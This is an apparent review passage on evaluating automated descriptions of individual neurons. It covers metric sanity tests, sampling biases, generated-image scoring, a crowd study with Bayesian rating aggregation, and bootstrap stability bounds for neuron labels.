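Averaging also hides some weak results. The lab's web page for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the requirement as 90% in each setting, and only correlation and cosine similarity meet it. In the output layer of a network for recognising places, missing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons. The cut-off for counting a neuron as active is a likely cause. If the neuron is active on far fewer images than contain the concept, IoU is nearly equal to precision, which does not fall on average when labels go missing at random. IoU is therefore reliable only with a sensible cut-off, which is hard to choose for a neuron whose function is unknown.

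Random labels also imitate bad descriptions only crudely, since real mistakes tend to involve related things, such as "animal" for "dog". The researchers therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test with broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The five passing metrics still fell for over 99% of neurons. AUC fell for 52%, up from 17% with random labels, but still failed the test.

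### Neurons whose function is known

The sanity checks compare a correct description with a damaged copy of it. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric picks out the correct description from many others. They scored every pairing of neuron and description, such as 1,000 output neurons with 1,000 class names, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. A perfect ordering gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. The last column of the table gives averages over ten setups.

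Recall averaged 0.672, but its scores differed greatly between two of these setups. It scored 0.999 when the choice was among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only from nearly 1 to 0.940. Recall thus works well as long as no proposed description is too general, but a method that writes free text can propose an overly general one for any neuron.

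AUPRC ranked first, ahead of correlation, in the three setups that took their concept labels from SigLIP instead of the dataset. In the hardest of these, it scored 0.751 against 0.703 for correlation. These setups are closer to ordinary use, because there is rarely a labelled dataset that covers everything a hidden neuron responds to. All ten setups use units that training or construction tied to a named concept, so the ranking may not hold for hidden neurons.

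### Top-and-random sampling

Simulation for language models usually relies on a small sample because each prediction requires a large model. Steven Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Anthropic's studies of sparse autoencoders used similar samples. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this sampling with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation, which had passed both tests, failed.

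The invented neuron above shows why. Its damaged concept vector has 50 wrong labels among 50,000 images, so a random sample of 25 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one, and the score cannot change unless it does. In the researchers' simulation of a neuron that activates on 1 input in 1,000, the score dropped in 2.7% of trials. Oversampling inputs that strongly activate the neuron is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it, which matters because labelling a whole dataset by hand is expensive.

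Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found the problem in practice. They tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions, all with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, compared with an F1 of zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. For instance, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

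Huang and colleagues give an example of how a high simulation score can hide such errors. If a neuron activates only on "2000", the description "years 2000 and 2001" has a precision of one half. Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the simulation score can still be perfect. Among the 300 descriptions, simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. This figure overstates the problem, since the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1 and had little room to vary. They also counted any activation above zero, which lowers the recall of a description meant for the strongest activations. Even so, a precision of 0.64 means that over a third of the inputs that fitted a top-rated description did not activate the neuron.

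*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) repeats the criticism that automated scoring depends too much on recall, so broad descriptions score well even when they are inaccurate.

### Scores based on generated images

Generated images create the opposite bias. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from each description and compares the neuron's activations on them with those on ordinary control images, using inverse AUC and a version of MAD. As a check, the researchers scored output neurons in four networks. The true class name got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names got between 0.44 and 0.49.

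Random names are easy to reject, but overly specific ones can still score well. Pictures generated from "dog" would activate the pets neuron about as well as pictures generated from "pet", so both descriptions would get high scores. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the concept vector, which labels generated pictures as containing the concept and control images as lacking it, although some control images do contain it. Because the vector is already missing these labels, a metric that is sensitive to missing labels would give misleading results. Studies of this kind use metrics that are insensitive to them, and those metrics favour descriptions that are too specific.

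In CoSy's benchmark, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on 50 hidden neurons of ResNet-50, and MILAN's had 0.44. CLIP-Dissect's labels therefore name things that activate these neurons, but they may cover only a small part of what each neuron responds to. MILAN's low score may partly reflect labels like "white areas", which an image generator cannot easily draw.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest several remedies. Researchers could measure precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for text. Crowd workers could measure the recall. A separate model could also label every image, generated or existing, to fill in the missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest combining metrics with opposite biases, such as AUC and inverse AUC. The harmonic mean of these two passed both tests on simulated neurons, but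 it scored only 89% on the missing labels test for the hidden neurons of ResNet-50.

New description methods still use generated images. *LINE* (2026) uses CoSy's two scores, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports similar scores and a simulation correlation, which gives some protection against overly narrow labels.

### The lab's own earlier evidence

By these standards, the crowd studies of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect measured something close to recall. Workers rated ten images as a group rather than individually, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a less precise way of asking the same question. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the raters, since someone who sees ten dogs may well rate "animal" below "dog".

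Bai and colleagues used generated images to choose among candidate descriptions. This method is biased toward descriptions that are too narrow, because images made from them can activate the neuron as strongly as images made from the right description. The candidates tend to be too broad, so the two biases may partly cancel out, but the final descriptions did poorly when the lab later scored them by correlation.

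CLIP-Dissect's case is less clear. Its SoftWPMI measure is a variant of WPMI, whose basic form is

WPMI = Σ (log *c*ᵢ − λ log *c̄*), summed over active inputs

where λ sets the size of the penalty for common concepts. For an ideal neuron, doubling the labels lowers the score by λ log 2, or about 0.69λ, per active input, however rare the concept is. WPMI can therefore pass the Extra Labels Test, but only if λ is large enough. In three of the eight settings it never fell, and in the other five it fell for 79% to 100% of neurons. Oikarinen and Weng also used a version of WPMI to evaluate CLIP-Dissect's labels, and such a comparison favours the method that optimises the measure.

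The lab's strongest earlier result by this standard is the simulation test in *Linear Explanations*, which computed correlation without oversampling the top images.

### What a good score leaves out

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not make a metric reliable. Cosine similarity passes both but is seriously flawed because it depends on a neuron's average activation. That average has no functional importance, since the next layer can compensate for it. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature units, cosine similarity's score on the known-neuron test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other metric's score stayed the same. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first.

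NeuronEval also covers only input-based descriptions, which describe what activates a neuron, and not output-based ones, which describe its effect on the network's output. Both kinds matter for the neuron that responds to varied text but helps to produce the name "John". In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions in both ways and got the best results by combining methods of both kinds.

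Huang and colleagues directly tested neurons' effect on output. On tasks such as naming the year after a given one, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt. If the neuron carried the concept, the answer should have changed to match that prompt. They found little or no such effect. This is a demanding test for a single neuron, since many others may carry the same information, but the result means that an accurate description of a neuron's inputs is a poor guide to which neuron to edit.

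These metrics also cannot distinguish a bad description from a neuron that has no simple description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by not using descriptions. They show a person or a language model five short texts, four of which activate a sparse autoencoder feature, and ask which one does not belong. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 features and averaged 64%, or 78% for texts with the strongest activations. Only one feature in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores ranked the features similarly to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

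Most of those features therefore have a recognisable pattern, and a bad score for their descriptions would suggest a problem with the describing method. The same test on image neurons could help explain the low correlations of Linear Explanations. It cannot replace a check of the description itself, because the intruder comes from text that activates some other feature and is usually about a different subject. Spotting it rarely requires a distinction as fine as the one between "pet" and "animal".

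## How much data a verdict needs: the 2026 crowd study and the statistical bounds

Oikarinen and colleagues preferred correlation to the ratings used in earlier crowd studies because it falls when a description is too broad or too narrow. Measuring it by hand is expensive because people must judge whether the concept is present in every image in the probing dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk cost about $0.004 per image, so collecting three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600 for one description of one neuron. The lab's crowd study, *Beyond Top Activations*, reduced the cost to $2.16 by showing workers fewer images and combining their answers more carefully.

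### Choosing which images to show

A random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 83% chance of containing none of them, and then the correlation can't be computed.

The lab's method picks images according to how much they contribute to the correlation. Let *u*ᵢ be the neuron's activation on image *i* after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and let *v*ᵢ be the concept value treated in the same way. The correlation is the average of *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all images. The estimate is least noisy if the chance of picking an image is proportional to |*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ|. Nobody knows *v*ᵢ before the workers have answered, so SigLIP supplies a guess. The probability of picking image *i* is then

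*q*ᵢ = 0.8 *s*ᵢ + 0.2 / *N*

where *s*ᵢ is the probability based on SigLIP's guess and *N* is the number of images. The second term gives every image some chance, including those that SigLIP gets wrong.

The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling by multiplying each sampled product by (1/*N*) / *q*ᵢ. If the method picks an image 100 times as often as a random draw would, that image counts for a hundredth as much. The top-and-random samples used for language models lacked this correction.

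SigLIP's mistakes at this stage therefore add noise to the score without biasing it. The researchers checked this on 2,048 neurons with error-free labels, using 180 images for each. When SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the correlation estimated with guided sampling was off by 9% on average, against 68% with random sampling. When SigLIP did little better than guessing, both methods were off by 27%. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that guided sampling needs about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

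### Combining the workers' answers

A worker sees a description and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept. The task takes about 15 seconds, and workers get about 23% of answers wrong. At that error rate, false positives can easily outnumber true positives when the concept is rare.

Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present:

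P(present | ratings) = *L*₁π / (*L*₁π + *L*₀(1 − π))

Here π is the prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. *L*₁ is the chance of getting these ratings if the concept is present, and *L*₀ the chance if it is absent.

If π is 0.05 and two of three workers select an image, then *L*₁ = 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.136 and *L*₀ = 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.041. The rule then gives a 15% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would have counted it as present. If all three workers select the image, the probability rises to 66%.

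One version of the method uses the same prior, 0.05, for every image. The other takes the prior from SigLIP, so the score mixes human and machine judgement. If SigLIP's prior in the example were 0.60, two votes out of three would raise the probability to 0.83.

The researchers tried both versions on ten ResNet-50 neurons for which ImageNet's labels gave the right answers. At the size they chose for the main study, they expected the correlation to be off by about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description without SigLIP. That comparison probably overstates SigLIP's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on ImageNet classes they had picked for being unambiguous.

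### What the study found

The main study covered 100 random neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. It compared five methods, each limited to one description per neuron. Two of them, INVERT (2023) and MAIA (2024), came from outside the lab. INVERT picks the concept with the highest AUC from a list, and MAIA has a language model write and run its own experiments on the neuron. With 180 images and three raters per description, the 1,000 descriptions took 540,000 ratings and cost $2,160.

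The table gives the average correlation over the two networks under three ways of combining the same ratings.

| Method | SigLIP prior | Uniform prior | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| MAIA | 0.113 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.090 |

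Crowd workers had clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect when they saw only top images, but it now scores below CLIP-Dissect in every column. The lab gives two reasons, which also apply to MAIA. Both methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most, so their descriptions are often too specific to cover weaker activations, and the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. The first reason seems at odds with the vague labels Describe-and-Dissect often writes, such as "patterned items", but a method can be too specific on one neuron and too vague on the next, and both errors lower the correlation.

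The size of Describe-and-Dissect's decline depends on the column. On ResNet-50, the network in the earlier crowd study, it ties with CLIP-Dissect at 0.098 under a majority vote. It ranks last only when the SigLIP prior is used, and in the other two columns it beats both INVERT and MAIA. The human ratings alone therefore show that it has lost its earlier lead, but they give only weak evidence that it is worse.

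### How much the winner owes to SigLIP

Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to help generate its descriptions, and the SigLIP prior also helps score them. Switching from the uniform prior to the SigLIP prior raises every method's score, but the increase is 87% for Linear Explanations and 50% for CLIP-Dissect. Some of this increase is legitimate, because a better prior removes noise that would lower correlations. Some of it may come from a bias toward descriptions that SigLIP helped produce.

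The lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant with the uniform prior (*p* = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16), but it is with the SigLIP prior (*p* < 0.005 on both). The leads over the other three methods are significant with either prior. The researchers used a two-sample test, which ignores that all the methods described the same neurons. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron might have shown whether the lead over CLIP-Dissect is real without more data.

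Two checks address the suspicion of bias. Linear Explanations also come first on both networks under a majority vote, which does not use SigLIP. When the researchers replaced the prior with one from SigLIP 2, a newer model, the order of the five methods stayed the same and Linear Explanations scored 0.219. The second check is weak because SigLIP and SigLIP 2 belong to the same family.

The most independent evidence comes from repeating a test from Describe-and-Dissect. In this test, the ResNet-50 neuron whose description is closest to a class name is used to detect that class in another image collection.

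| Classes | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

The figures are average AUCs. SigLIP is not used in the scoring here, and Linear Explanations still come first in all three rows, though by only 0.001 on Places365. Describe-and-Dissect scores below CLIP-Dissect in every row. Class names are short, which may favour methods that give short labels. Overall, Linear Explanations probably perform best, but by a smaller margin than the headline scores suggest.

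### A low score for the best method

Even the best average correlation, 0.213, is low, corresponding to less than 5% of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.213² = 0.045). Rating errors account for part of the shortfall, since the same one-concept descriptions scored higher in the simulation test, where SigLIP did all the labelling. The workers agreed poorly with one another. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.19 for those of ViT-B/16. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when rating images for the ten test neurons.

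The average also includes very different neurons. Several neurons in ViT-B/16 had descriptions that correlated above 0.5 with their activations, including a neuron that seems to activate only on mountain goats. The researchers saw nothing comparable in ResNet-50. One neuron there activates on both trains and invertebrates, so no single phrase could describe it well.

The ranking may not carry over to other settings. Both layers are late ones in ImageNet networks, where neurons often respond to animal species. Network Dissection's Broden labels might do better on early layers or on networks that recognise places. The lab also expects language-model methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to describe from top activations alone. Mechanical Turk workers may give low ratings to accurate descriptions that take expert knowledge to apply.

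The researchers also used dated language models, running Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1-8B and MAIA with GPT-4o, which are both far behind the models of late 2026. A stronger model could make the descriptions more consistent, but it would still miss the weaker activations if it saw only the images that activate the neuron most. *LINE*, a language-model method from April 2026, gives more exact labels than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in some of its examples, such as "hen" where they have "chicken". Its researchers also edited photographs to remove the object a label names. Removing a volcano or a steam train cut the matching neuron's activation to almost zero. This is good evidence that the object causes the strong activations, but it doesn't show what else activates the neuron.

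### Whether other images would give the same answer

All these scores depend on the images in the probing dataset, and a different label might have won with other images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse this risk by treating neuron description as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches human labels on a training set, while neuron description searches a list of concepts for one that matches a given neuron on a probing dataset. In both cases the best match may be due to chance, and a longer list of concepts makes this more likely.

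Learning theory has a standard way to limit this. Take one concept and a metric such as accuracy. With *n* random images, the measured score will be close to the true score, meaning the score over all the images that the dataset could have contained. Let *r* be a margin that the error exceeds with a probability of at most δ/|*C*|, where |*C*| is the number of concepts. The chance that any of the |*C*| scores is off by more than *r* is then at most δ. For accuracy this gives

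*r* = √( ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*) )

and for AUC

*r* = √( ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) )

where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept.

The true score of the chosen label is therefore at most 2*r* below that of the best label in the list, because the chosen label's score on the dataset can be at most *r* too high and the best label's at most *r* too low.

In an example that is not in the paper, with 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), *r* is about 0.01 for accuracy and 0.33 for the AUC of a concept that appears in 0.1% of images. The guarantee allows a gap of twice *r* from the best label, which is 0.65 for AUC, so even if the best label had a perfect AUC of 1, the chosen label could do worse than guessing. The length of the list matters much less, since going from 1,000 concepts to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words raises *r* for accuracy only from 0.010 to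 0.012.

Yan and colleagues also ran simulations, in which errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many images. Accuracy converged fastest. For a concept in 0.1% of images, AUC and precision were much less reliable than IoU and recall (the paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall"). Precision was less reliable because it depends only on the few images that contain the concept. They found no formula for correlation, but its error shrank at a similar rate in experiments.

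They suggest that such results can help researchers choose a metric, but a small margin of error is a poor reason to choose one. Accuracy is easy to estimate for rare concepts because it hardly changes, which is also why it failed the lab's sanity checks. For a neuron that perfectly matches a concept found in 0.1% of images, the correct label's accuracy is only 0.001 higher than that of a label that fits no image, a difference one tenth the size of the 0.01 margin of error.

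The bound also guarantees only that the chosen label is nearly as good as the best one in the list, which may itself be bad. It requires a finite list fixed in advance, which CLIP-Dissect has and Describe-and-Dissect does not. It also assumes that new images come from the same source as the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues open by warning that a chest X-ray network's "lung opacity" neuron might really respond to markings that a hospital adds to its images. If sicker patients come from that hospital, "lung opacity" would score well on any number of further images from the same source. The bound would not reveal the mistake, and the method could correct it only if the list contained a phrase for the markings.

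### Resampling the probing dataset

The paper's second tool uses the bootstrap, a common statistical technique, to measure directly how easily a label changes. It draws 100 new datasets of the same size from the original by picking images at random, with repeats allowed. The describing method runs on each dataset, and each label it gives counts as one vote. The procedure then collects labels, starting with the most common, until they have at least 95 of the 100 votes. The neuron's description is stable if this set has only one label, but not if it has seven.

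Resampling takes modest extra computation, because the network and CLIP need to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with Broden's 1,198 concepts and more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

In the ResNet-50 examples, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, perhaps because Network Dissection also uses where in the image the neuron activates. CLIP-Dissect's labels were often more abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The table shows the share of runs that gave the most common label, averaged over neurons, and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

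| Network | Network Dissection: top label | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Network Dissection: labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

The order reverses on ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, so the advantage belongs to particular networks and not to Network Dissection in general.

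A stable label can still be wrong. The dummy method that called every neuron "depictions" would be perfectly stable. Network Dissection's labels were most stable on ViT-B/16, but in the lab's simulation test its labels for that network had an average correlation of 0.034, against 0.185 for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison is rough because the two experiments fed Network Dissection the network's activations in different ways. Instability is more informative, because when 100 resamples of the same images produce six labels for a neuron, a reader has good reason not to rely on any one of them, although the six may be near-synonyms.

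Yan and colleagues also prove a probabilistic guarantee that the set of labels contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is in the list and its true score exceeds every other concept's by a clear margin. The margin determines *p*, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label. If the set holds 95 of the 100 votes but not the right concept, that concept got at most five votes, which is very unlikely when most runs are right. The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the resulting probability, with *p* and 1 − *p* exchanged, so it is safer to rely on the argument in words.

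Both assumptions are hard to meet. The first fails when a neuron responds to something the list has no word for, and the second can fail when there are close competitors such as "chicken" and "hen".

The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, although they all resample the same probing dataset. If the runs were independent and each had only a 10% chance of being right, the right concept would still get more than five votes about 94% of the time. But an unlucky set of images can make nearly all the runs wrong at once. If the dataset contains no pictures of trains, for instance, none of the 100 resamples will show that a neuron responds to them.
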